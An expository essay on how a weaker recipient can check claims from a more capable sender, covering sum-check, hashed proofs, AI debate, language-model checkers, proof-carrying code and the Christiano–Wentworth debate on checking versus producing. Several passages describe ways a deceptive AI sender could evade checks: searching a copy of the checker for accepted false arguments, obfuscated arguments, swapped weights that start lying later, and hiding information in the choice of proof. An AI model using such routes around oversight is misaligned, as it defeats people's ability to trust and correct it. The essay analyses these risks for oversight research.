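A transcript of a sum-check conversation proves nothing, because a sender who writes both sides can choose challenges that fit a false claim. For example, a sender who knows that the first challenge will be 2 can falsely claim a total of 13 and send 8X³ − X² + 4X + 1. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 are 1 and 12, which add up to 13 as required, and its value at 2 is 69, the same as the honest polynomial's. The sender can answer truthfully from there on.

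Instead, the sender could write a table of its answers to every possible challenge. With the small prime 101, the table holds one polynomial for the first round, 101 for the second and 10,201 for the third. The recipient picks three random numbers, looks up the three matching polynomials and carries out the usual checks. Because the sender completed the table before the recipient picked its numbers, a false total passes with probability at most 5/101, or about 5%. The chance that it passes five times in a row, with fresh numbers each time, is below one in a million.

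This table is a simple *probabilistically checkable proof*. Such a table soon becomes too long, but much shorter proofs are enough for claims in NP. Thaler writes that a mathematician could become highly confident of a theorem by looking at only a few symbols of a proof in a mildly redundant format. The redundancy spreads any error over much of the proof, so checking a few random places is likely to reveal it. The best of these proofs grow in length only slightly faster than the computations they certify.

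A recipient of a fixed message can therefore still check claims in NP with very little reading, without assuming any limit on the sender's abilities. But it must receive the whole text, and it loses most of what interaction adds for claims outside NP. A full table of answers for the board game would be exponentially long, and most researchers doubt that a short fixed message could replace it, even if the recipient tests the message at random.

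Hashing can shorten the message itself. In a construction by Micali, the sender computes the long text but sends only a fingerprint of it and the few parts that the recipient would have read. A hash function uses the fingerprint to select those parts, so the sender can't choose them directly. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* traces this construction to work by Kilian and by Fiat and Shamir. The sender can still change its text and try again. In the sum-check example with p = 101, a lie in the first round has up to a 3% chance of success, so a sender that tries out false polynomials in private would need about 34 attempts on average before the hash gives a challenge that fails to expose the lie. With p near 2^128, it would need about 10^38 attempts.

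*Lower Bound on SNARGs in the Random Oracle Model* (2022) accordingly defines the soundness of such proofs only against senders that evaluate the hash function a limited number of times. Like *Sable*, it treats the hash function as perfectly random, and developers replace it with a real one without a proof that this is safe. A sender far ahead of the recipient in mathematics might know a shortcut through the real function, and nothing in the message would show that it had used one. A sender that supplied the hash function could have built the shortcut in. A recipient that distrusts such a sender is better off with the long text.

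### Claims that rest on human judgment

So far, the recipient could write the whole claim as a formula. But many claims also depend on information such as a lawyer's opinion of a clause, a database entry or the result of an experiment. Computer scientists model the source of such information as an *oracle*, which a computation can query but not inspect. The recipient can query the oracle too, but each question takes time or money, so the goal is to ask far fewer questions than the sender did.

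Sum-check doesn't work with an oracle, because its last step evaluates g at (2, 3, 6). A formula has a value there. But if g stood for a lawyer's answers to eight yes-or-no questions, numbered from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), no question would be numbered (2, 3, 6).

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (2025) that no other method can fill this gap for all computations. Suppose a computation asks a million questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is even. A sender that misreports one answer reverses the result. A recipient that repeats 1,000 of the questions at random has only a 0.1% chance of finding the false answer, and must repeat nearly all of them to be confident. Letting the sender and recipient exchange messages doesn't remove the obstacle, nor does assuming that the sender has limited computing power.

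Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, found two exceptions. One is a *robust* computation, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the claim is that most of a million answers are "yes", and a sender would have to falsify 10% of them to reverse the result. A recipient that checks 50 random answers would miss all the false ones only 0.5% of the time. The sender has to commit to its full list of answers before the recipient draws the sample. It also has to prove that the computation gives the claimed result on these answers. If later questions depend on earlier answers, a sender might adjust one batch of answers to fit another, so it must also send a short checksum of every batch at the start.

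The other exception is an oracle whose answers follow a polynomial of low degree. One random question is then enough because, as in sum-check, two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere. Human judgment doesn't have this structure. A database can be extended to a polynomial of low degree, but somebody the recipient trusts would have to calculate the extra values, and calculating a single one can require a pass through the whole database.

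Chen, Kalai and Xi's protocol for polynomial oracles and their fastest protocol for robust computations both rely on cryptography. Their other protocols for robust computations are sound even against a sender with unlimited computing power, so those are the ones that suit a recipient whose sender is far more capable.

It is debatable how often claims about human judgment are robust. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that hinges on one person's answer doesn't mean much. They suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. The assumption seems right for a claim such as "most doctors would prefer this treatment plan", but not for "no clause in this contract is harmful", which is false if even one clause in a thousand is harmful. Asking five lawyers about every clause makes each verdict more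 reliable, but the sender can still make the false claim pass by misreporting the verdict on one clause.

*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) shows that a sender can also prove a robust computation in a single message. The recipient must first generate a secret key and send the matching public data to the sender. The key hides which answers the recipient will check. If the sender could predict them, it could lie about the rest. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that this attack defeats every checker that is public and uses no randomness, unless the checker asks about a large share of the answers or the public data is long. Their proof works even for a simple majority vote.

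If the oracle digitally signs each answer, the secret key becomes unnecessary. Anyone can then check the sender's proof without querying the oracle, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. A database provider, for example, could sign its records. The recipient still relies on the oracle being right and on the sender being unable to forge signatures or break the cryptography behind the proof.

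### Two senders who disagree

The recipient can also get help from a second sender. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. In the example with a million answers, the opponent names one answer it considers false, and the judge has to check only that one. Chen and colleagues explain that with two debaters, a judge can decide everything in PSPACE even when the computation consults an oracle.

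*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large change to a program might go. The opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The program's author defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The opponent disputes one step, a call to library code. The author quotes the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that it is for a different version from the one in use. The judge can settle this by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the program.

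Chen and colleagues doubt some of the assumptions behind debate. Debate requires two systems of about equal ability whose training gives them a reason to oppose each other. One of them must also tell the truth, which depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

Even an honest debater of equal ability can fail to find the flaw in a false argument. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a 2,000-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A quick calculation with remainders shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to find out which. If the rules make it attack a single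 claim, it will almost certainly attack a true one and lose. The judge could run the quick calculation itself in this example, but in a debate about something it cannot calculate, it would side with the dishonest debater.

Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen unplanned in debate experiments. A 2024 protocol avoids the problem by making the debaters write out their whole argument in a form a person could judge, but this loses much of the efficiency that debate was meant to provide.

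In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' new protocol, the opponent no longer has to locate the flaw. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. For the thousand ranges, Bob could give each claim a probability of 99.9%. If exactly one range contains a factor, this is a fair estimate for each claim, and Bob can give it while being certain that the argument as a whole is false. Bob wins because Alice doesn't know where the factor is either and so can't show that any of his numbers is wrong.

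This restricts which arguments an honest prover can use. If the number were prime, Bob could still answer 99.9% for every range, and Alice would have to show that such a small difference from 100% matters. Her argument would be *unstable*, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts change the conclusion. The protocol guarantees that an honest Alice can win only if she finds at least one stable argument. For a prime number, she might instead use a Pratt certificate, whose few steps the judge can check directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust unstable arguments anyway when the parts are imprecise human judgments.

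Bob can beat a false argument on average, whether or not it is stable, using about as much computation as Alice does. The theorem behind this was wrong in an earlier preprint because of how the preprint defined stability, and three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

The guarantee also differs from sum-check's. It is an average over many questions and describes which strategies are rewarded when two systems are trained, so a judge who has watched one debate doesn't get a bound on the chance that this particular answer is wrong. Somebody also has to provide Bob, which is easier for a company that can train a second model than for a recipient who has one message from one source.

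### Checkers who tire and make mistakes

A computer acting as the recipient almost always carries out its checks correctly, but a person gets tired, misreads things and makes arithmetic mistakes. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave out these human mistakes because they treat human answers as the standard of correctness. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead makes the person the checker and includes the mistakes in its calculation.

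One example is a claimed product of two large tables of numbers, A × B = C. Multiplying A by B takes a long time. Freivalds' check is quicker. It takes a random column x of zeros and ones, multiplies B by x and then A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by x. If C is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time. The probability that a wrong C passes five checks, each with a new random x, is at most 1/32, or about 3%.

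Now suppose the person slips in 2% of the checks and sees a mismatch where there is none. Five checks would then reject a correct table about 10% of the time, and fifty would reject it 64% of the time. More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. If time is fixed, more checks also leave less time for each, which makes slips more likely. Zhang and colleagues work out which numbers of checks, if any, meet the targets for both kinds of error. In their example, five random checks meet both targets, but multiplying the tables directly with the same total effort does not. However, they assumed the figures for mental effort and did not test any people.

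Suppose a conference organizer has to decide whether a schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 200 requirements and breaks one of them, a random check finds the conflict with probability 1/200. After 200 random checks, the organizer would still miss it 37% of the time, whereas checking each requirement once would find it for certain. Random checks save work only if a false claim fails a large share of them, as it does in Freivalds' check and in sum-check. A plain list of requirements doesn't have this property, and neither do most arguments in ordinary prose.

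Zhang and colleagues review earlier studies with people that give reasons for caution. In one experiment, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges spotted some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. When people questioned a single adviser arguing for a wrong answer, many of their errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In a fact-checking study, explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

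A language model can do the checking, which makes fatigue less of a problem. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defends its answer to a multiple-choice question with three to five separate subclaims. A second model challenges the weakest of them, then accepts or rejects the answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 defending and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checking, the checker accepted 77% of the answers to a set of graduate-level science questions without revision. Of these, 84.2% were correct, about 30 percentage points more than among the remaining answers. With GPT-5.4 defending and a smaller model from the same family checking, the checker accepted only 43% of the answers without revision, but 97.6% of those were correct.

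Acceptance by the second model is useful evidence, but about one in six of the answers that Haiku accepted was wrong. Sedoc and colleagues say that the guarantees of interactive proofs don't carry over, because no theorem limits the mistakes either model can make. In two later stress tests, the defending model had instructions to argue for a wrong answer, and the checker rejected most of these arguments. That rejection rate is an average over the arguments the model happened to produce, and a sender with a copy of the checker could search for arguments it accepts.

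The method can also fail when the questions are too hard for the checker. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, the answers that the checker accepted and rejected were equally accurate for some of the weaker pairs of models. For others, the rejected answers were more often correct.

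## What can be proved about a program before it is run?

A computer follows fixed rules, so a claim about everything a program could do is mathematical and can have a formal proof. One such claim is that the program never writes outside its own memory. A recipient who gets the proof along with the program can check it before running the program.

This is the idea behind Necula's proof-carrying code, which began with operating systems. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted an operating system to accept code from untrusted sources and still run it at full speed.

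### From a program to a formula

One of their examples concerns a *kernel*, the core program of an operating system. The kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user, and each entry consists of a tag and a number. Users may send the kernel code that reads their own entry, but the code may change the number only if the tag isn't zero. One user sends seven machine instructions that add 1 to the number when the tag allows it. The check goes as follows:

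1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. It promises that when the user's code starts, a slot in the processor called r0 will hold the address of the user's tag. The code may read that address and the one 8 bytes further on, where the number is. It may write to the number's address if the tag isn't zero. The policy also lists the logical rules that a proof may use.
2. A *generator* turns the code into a formula. It starts at the last instruction and works backwards, collecting the permissions that the code needs. The instruction that stores the new number needs permission to write. The instruction before it skips the storing if the tag is zero, so the requirement becomes "if the tag isn't zero, the code may write here". Two earlier instructions need permission to read.
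3. The sender proves the formula. This code reads the tag in a roundabout way, at address r0 + 8 − 8, so the proof has to show that this equals r0. The processor's numbers wrap around to 0 after 2^64 − 1, so the step is valid only if r0 starts out as a proper 64-bit number. The policy promises that too.
4. The recipient runs the generator on the code it received, then checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula. It never relies on a formula from the sender.

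The proof checker was about five pages of C code and took 1.4 milliseconds on this example.

To show that the method is sound, Necula and Lee describe an imaginary processor that halts whenever code reads or writes without permission. If the formula is true, the code never triggers such a halt, so it runs the same way on the real processor, which makes no such checks.

The trusted base in this argument includes the description of the processor, along with the generator, the logical rules and the checker. Necula and Lee left the processor's cache and timing out of that description because they considered them irrelevant. A proof about the imaginary processor therefore doesn't rule out an attack like Spectre, published in 2018, in which a program works out data it isn't allowed to read by timing its own memory accesses.

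### Four packet filters

Necula and Lee's main experiment used *packet filters*, small programs that select which incoming network packets to pass to an application. They run fastest inside the kernel, where a faulty one could damage the whole system. The policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Code, proof and symbol table | Checking time |
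|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP and address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it. Sometimes the search got stuck until a programmer supplied a fact about arithmetic.

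The usual method at the time was to interpret each filter and check its memory accesses while it ran. The proved filters were about ten times faster because they needed no such checks. The TCP filter saved as much time as it took to check its proof after 1,200 packets, a little over a second of traffic on the network the researchers used.

These filters were easy cases because their code only jumps forwards, so it can't loop. For a loop, the sender has to supply an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start of every pass, such as "the current address is still inside the packet". A dishonest sender gains nothing by supplying a false invariant, because the proof must show that the invariant holds when the loop begins and that each pass preserves it. Necula and Lee tried this with a 39-instruction checksum routine. They had to write the invariant by hand, but checking the proof took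 only 3.6 milliseconds.

Proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of a program if it contains long runs of "if" statements. Necula doubted that proving finished machine code would work for programs of realistic size. He thought it more promising to have the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, write the proof as it translates. Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) demonstrated such a compiler for Java. It produces machine code and a proof that the code obeys Java's typing rules, which prevent errors such as using an ordinary number as a memory address.

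### What the halting problem rules out

Two theorems seem to rule all of this out. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly report, for every program P and every input x, whether P eventually stops when given x. If such a program existed, someone could use it to build a second program that takes the text of any program, checks whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction.

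Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input, such as returning 0 for every input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

No method can always tell in advance whether a program will stay within permitted memory, because such a method would solve the halting problem. Any program can be modified to run inside permitted memory and write to a forbidden address only once it finishes. The modified program breaks the rule exactly if the original stops. Rice's theorem doesn't cover this case directly, because staying within permitted memory depends on how a program runs.

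(Both theorems assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has only finitely many states and must eventually stop or repeat one, but a single kilobyte of memory already allows 2^8,192 of them.)

Both theorems are about methods that must work for every program, so they don't prevent anyone from proving that the seven instructions in the kernel example are safe. A recipient can refuse any program that comes without a proof, so it never has to decide the hard cases.

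Under this rule, the recipient keeps soundness but will turn away some safe programs, so it loses completeness. Suppose a fixed set of sound rules could prove the safety of every program that takes no input and never breaks the memory rule. A recipient could then run any program that takes no input while searching through all possible proofs. It would eventually see a violation or find a proof, and so could decide whether any such program is safe, which is impossible. Therefore, for any fixed set of sound rules, some safe programs have no proof.

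An honest sender can usually avoid the programs that have no proof, because the same job can be done by many different programs. Necula and Lee point out that a producer who can't prove that an instruction is safe can insert a check in front of it, which makes the program slightly slower and the proof much easier. (The AI researcher John Wentworth uses the halting problem in a wider argument about whether checking is easier than producing.)

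The recipient can also enforce some properties itself. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (2025) describes a system for adding code to the Linux kernel. The code is written in a safe form of Rust, which ensures properties such as memory safety. It is harder to establish in advance whether the code will stop in time, so a small program stops the code if it runs too long. The recipient therefore doesn't need to know whether the code would ever have stopped on its own.

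### Does the recipient have to match the program's intelligence?

Hein and Baxter (2018) are more pessimistic in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*. They imagine a space probe whose AI meets a far more advanced alien AI and has the alien AI's entire code, perhaps because the aliens transmitted it as a signal. They argue that the probe's AI cannot prove the alien program safe, because it would have to be at least as powerful as that program to do so.

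Hein and Baxter's argument uses Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems of axioms and rules. If a system can prove the statement "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X. They let X be "the alien program is safe" and imagine the probe's AI searching through all possible proofs of X. They say the AI can't prove that if the search finds a proof, then X is true, because its powers of deduction are weaker than the alien program's.

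Löb's theorem implies that if the probe can't prove X, it also can't prove the statement about its search. But the theorem doesn't show that the probe can't prove X, which is the important step. Hein and Baxter get that step only by assuming that a weaker reasoner can't prove a stronger program safe, which is the question at issue.

Many properties of a program can be proved without understanding everything the program does. Suppose an alien program plays chess better than anyone on Earth, and its last few lines compare each chosen move with a list of legal moves and resign if the move isn't on it. Someone who would lose every game to the program can still prove that it never makes an illegal move. The proof needs to cover those lines and show that the rest of the program can't bypass or overwrite them, but it doesn't need to explain why any move is good.

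Hein and Baxter also have the probe look for the proof itself, and they don't consider a proof that arrives with the program, as in proof-carrying code. Whether a supplied proof would help depends on why the probe is weaker. If the probe only thinks more slowly, the supplied proof solves the problem, because the probe would eventually have found the same one by searching through all possible proofs. But if the proof relies on axioms the probe doesn't accept, the probe has to reject the proof or take the axioms on trust.

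Necula and Lee suggest a variation in which the sender proposes its own safety policy and the recipient first checks whether that policy guarantees basic safety. This would have the same problem, because a much more capable sender might propose a policy with a loophole that the recipient can't see. It is safer for the recipient to write the policy and let the sender do the extra work. Ordinary arithmetic was enough for the packet filters.

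Hein and Baxter are more convincing when they say that a weaker AI can't predict all the actions of a stronger one. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess program could play as well as it does. Their conclusion is also reasonable when the probe meets an alien machine it doesn't control, because a proof about some code is little help if the machine may be running different code.

### Verified systems and the code around them

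Some large programs now have formal proofs, and researchers have looked for errors in several of them. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein completed a proof that the C code meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years and was about 200,000 lines long. It assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, a few hundred lines of assembly code and the compiler were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine code for some processors.

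The assumption about the compiler was significant. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested, including some used for safety-critical systems, at some point produced machine code that gave wrong answers, without warning.

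One of these compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in CompCert's front end, which the proof did not cover. One bug made the compiled program evaluate "−1 ≤ x" as false, even though x could only be 0 or 1. CompCert's developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end.

Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could write −44,432 into a field that goes down only to −32,768. The next tool in the chain rejected these instructions, so they caused no silent errors. Yang and colleagues tested the version under development in early 2011 for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations. All the other compilers they tested had errors in the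 part that optimizes code, a part that CompCert's proof covers in its own case.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. It is notoriously hard to write protocols that keep such copies consistent when computers crash and messages get lost. In more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols.

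Eleven of these were in or around the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. One server separated commands with line breaks, so a client could make it run a second command by putting a line break inside a request. Another bug was in a function that the developers had verified, but their proof covered only the function's results, not how much memory it needed. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function used up its working memory and crashed the server.

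Two bugs were in specifications. The researchers changed seven lines so that a server no longer recognised duplicate requests, and it still passed verification. The developers agreed that the specification allowed this, but said their understanding of "linearizability", the property they had set out to prove, didn't exclude duplicates.

The last three were in the verification tools. A build tool read the verifier's report only as far as the line that counted errors, and missed a later line reporting that the proof-finding program had crashed. Whenever that happened, every program passed, even one containing a plainly false statement. Running out of memory could cause a crash, so a hostile sender might be able to trigger one by submitting a program that is very hard to analyse. Proof-carrying code is less exposed to this, because the recipient only checks a finished proof.

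For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users. Still, the location of the bugs suggests that the proofs prevented errors in the parts they covered. A recipient who accepts a verified program should spend its remaining effort on checking the specification and the code that connects the program to everything else.

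Few projects can devote 20 person-years to writing proofs, but AI systems are reducing the labor required. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose verifier fills in many proof steps automatically, but on only 27% in Lean. AI systems have since become much better at writing Lean proofs, as the mathematical results of 2026 show. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, and a recipient who lets the sender write the specification still has to read it carefully.

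### "Its advice will be good for us"

A sender can prove that a program stays within its memory, finishes within a million steps or returns a correctly sorted list, because people know how to specify these properties exactly. Other properties have no agreed specification.

Suppose a received program recommends how to divide a reservoir's water between farms and a city. The recipient could ask for a proof that the plan never uses more water than the reservoir holds and gives every household at least 50 litres a day. But whether the plan is good depends on how much this year's harvest matters compared with the risk of a drought next year, and on how people respond to the plan. The recipient could turn its priorities into a formula, and the sender could then prove that the plan scores highest, but this would not prove that the formula is right. Experts disagreed about what linearizability includes,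 even though it is a technical term for the behaviour of computers, and people are much less likely to agree on an exact definition of "good for us".

Hein and Baxter's X has the same problem. "The alien program is safe" has to be a logical statement before Löb's theorem can apply to it, and they never say what "safe" means.

If the received program is an AI, the properties that are easy to prove reveal very little about its advice. A language model, for example, produces each word through a fixed sequence of calculations with its weights. A proof that these calculations stay within permitted memory and finish on time usually doesn't depend on the values of the weights, so it would still hold if the sender replaced the weights of a model that advises honestly with those of one that lies, or that starts lying after a certain date.

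Proofs can also take a neural network's weights into account. In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved properties of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property limits the score a network can give to "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is far away and much slower. These proofs were possible because a few numbers, such as distances, speeds and angles, describe the situation, and the network chooses from a handful of recommendations. Nobody has a comparable description of every question people might ask an alien adviser, or of which answers would be acceptable.

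A recipient could still use such an AI for questions whose answers the recipient can check. It could ask for factors or formal proofs, and put a small verified program between the AI and the users to let through only the answers that pass. Even then, the AI would have some influence by choosing among correct answers. If a theorem has 1,024 acceptable proofs, choosing one can convey 10 bits of information. The recipient could limit this by reporting only that the theorem is true. The same arrangement wouldn't work for advice about the reservoir, because the program would have no specification to check the advice against.

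## Is checking an output generally easier than producing it?

Factors, formal proofs and memory-safe programs are easy to check, but most work that people hand to someone more capable has no certificate and no exact specification. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and John Wentworth disagree about whether checking such work is still easier than doing it. The question matters to them because people may hand much of AI safety research to AI systems, which helps only if people can tell good research from bad.

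### Examples from research, and programs that halt

Christiano thinks checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Physicists who could never have invented general relativity can confirm that it explains the known observations. Someone who receives a new computer chip can find out how good it is by running programs on it. Christiano thinks checking the chip's design and manufacturing process is almost certainly easier than creating them, though he has less first-hand experience in that area.

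In several of his examples, the recipient can run experiments or question the sender as well as inspect the output. The customer in his software example can run the program, ask the programmers what they did and why, and have them write good tests. He says that judging a machine-learning paper typically takes more data than the paper contains, such as data from an independent replication.

Wentworth thinks the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even if some of these solutions are far harder to find, he argues, this shows only that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy. His counterexample is writing a program that halts. A single line that prints a word is enough, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts.

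Several readers objected that this compares two different tasks. Writing a program that halts means producing one program, whereas Turing's theorem is about a method that has to work for every program. The one-line program is as easy to check as it is to write.

A commenter's example avoids this problem. Anyone with a computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes and state that the product has exactly two prime factors. A recipient who gets only the product would, as far as anyone knows, have to factor it to confirm this. Producing the claim is easier than checking it here, but only because the sender kept the two primes. A recipient who had them could check the claim in moments.

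Another commenter pointed out that, for a fixed yes-or-no question, checking never has to be harder than producing, because the checker can repeat the producer's work. This is true, but it doesn't help a recipient too weak to repeat the work.

### Sending unclear work back

Christiano replied to the halting example that a recipient can reject an output that is hard to check and ask for another. He gave the example of someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high. A twelve-inch pile is easy to make and check. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and an argument about what "high" means, but the recipient can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can tell the sender to try again. Necula's recipients do the same when they refuse any program without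 a proof.

Wentworth answered that the main difficulty is flawed work that looks fine, rather than borderline cases. A recipient sends back only work that looks unclear, so a hostile sender searches for flawed work that the recipient will accept. He thinks peer review seems easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If missing one carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper. Christiano replied that under such a penalty nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thinks a meaningful chance of catching a cheat is enough for delegating work to AI.

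Whether that is enough depends on what happens after a cheat succeeds. A 20% chance of prison may deter an accountant from committing fraud, and a company can usually survive the frauds it misses. But if a flaw gives the sender control of the recipient's computers, missing it once may leave the recipient unable to punish anyone.

The two disagree less about software than their general claims suggest. Christiano accepts that it is much harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software, because the defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. He proposes having another AI system look for flaws, so that people only have to confirm the ones it reports. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that would be hard to confirm even after someone pointed it out.

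Wentworth said he wouldn't expect to notice such examples even if they were common, so the fact that nobody has produced one is weak evidence. He pointed instead to juries, whose unreliability suggests that one lawyer can expose a hole in another's case without the jurors being able to tell. (Juries may be unreliable for other reasons, as a reader replied.)

Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees. If many flaws were impossible to confirm, there should also be many that take an expert ten or a hundred hours, and people can look for those. In software, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by carrying out the attack. Christiano had also looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out.

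He seems to be right about software, where an attack either works or doesn't. But other arguments can contain flaws that nobody can point out. In the debate about the 2,000-digit number, the honest debater knows that one of the thousand claims is false but can't say which, so the judge has no specific error to check.

Confirming one flaw is also different from confirming that there are none, as a commenter objected. Suppose programmers fix each flaw an AI system reports until it reports no more. The program may now be sound, or the system may have missed or withheld a flaw, and the programmers would see the same thing in each case. Flaws that are easy to confirm can also be hard to fix. A medical test can avoid false alarms by never reporting the disease, or avoid missed cases by always reporting it, but avoiding both is far harder.

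### The air conditioner with one hose

Wentworth's more general worry is that recipients don't know what to look for. A customer can tell at once that a chair is comfortable, but may discover only after long use that it gives them a sore neck. Some readers replied that checking a chair can be hard without being harder than building one. Wentworth answered that, with AI, a single property people can't check is enough to cause disaster if their survival depends on it.

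In 2022 Wentworth and Christiano argued about a household example. Wentworth claimed that the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, a portable unit with one hose, had a major flaw that most buyers don't notice. A two-hose unit draws in outdoor air through one hose, heats it and blows it out through the other. A one-hose unit blows out air from the room instead, so outdoor air leaks in elsewhere to replace it. Buyers feel the cold air from the unit but don't realize that the unit also causes warm air to leak in.

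In *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth describes this as a small test of his broader view that many serious problems persist because most people don't notice them. If that view is right, people might also overlook a fatal problem with AI. He had picked the example to suit his case, so he thought a win would be only weak evidence for his view and a loss would be more informative.

Christiano estimated that having one hose makes an air conditioner 25–30% less efficient, citing official energy ratings and tests by the review site Wirecutter. Both checks had weaknesses. Wirecutter had measured the temperature only within six feet of the air conditioner. The official rating gave 80% weight to conditions in which outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than indoor air, so warm air leaking in would matter little.

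Wentworth announced his own test in advance. He would run his one-hose unit in a bedroom on a hot day, with and without a second hose made of cardboard, and measure how much cooler the room was than the air outside. He gave about a 90% chance that two hoses would increase this difference by at least 50%, and his median guess was that they would double it. Christiano's estimate implied an increase of 33–43%.

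| Fan setting | Difference with one hose | Difference with two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |

Both predictions were too high. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (Wentworth, 2022) attributes this to the measure used. Even with the unit off, the room was 13.1°F cooler than the air outside, probably because neighbouring rooms were cooler or because it warmed up slowly, so most of the difference had nothing to do with either hose. Wentworth then used the room's temperature with the unit off as the baseline. With the fan on high, the unit cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, which matches his median guess.

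He had chosen this comparison after seeing the data, and he warned readers to be suspicious of it. It also doesn't account for the outside air, which had cooled by several degrees when he measured the room with the unit off. Subtracting 13.1°F from the differences in the table's second row gives 5.6°F and 9.1°F, an increase of about 63% instead of 100%.

Christiano's estimate had problems too. Exhaust air carries heat out of the room and the outdoor air that replaces it brings heat in, each in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room. If it is 90°F outside, 80°F inside and 130°F in the exhaust, the unit loses 10/50, or 20%, of its cooling. But the exhaust from Wentworth's unit was only 98–100°F. With the measured temperatures, Christiano's formula gives a 75% to 180% increase in cooling from adding a second hose.

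Christiano had also missed that blowing air out of a building reduces the amount that leaks out by itself, so the extra inflow can be only about half the exhaust. A commenter who had worked as an energy-efficiency consultant pointed this out. Christiano said that his two errors happened to cancel and kept his estimate of a 25–30% loss for a typical case. He raised it to 35–40% after considering moisture in the incoming air. With that loss, a two-hose unit cools 54–67% more than a one-hose unit.

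Once Wentworth had explained the flaw, everyone could confirm it quickly, as Christiano would expect. The size of the flaw was much harder to establish. It took a dozen thermometers and corrections from several readers to get the estimates reasonably close, and they still differed.

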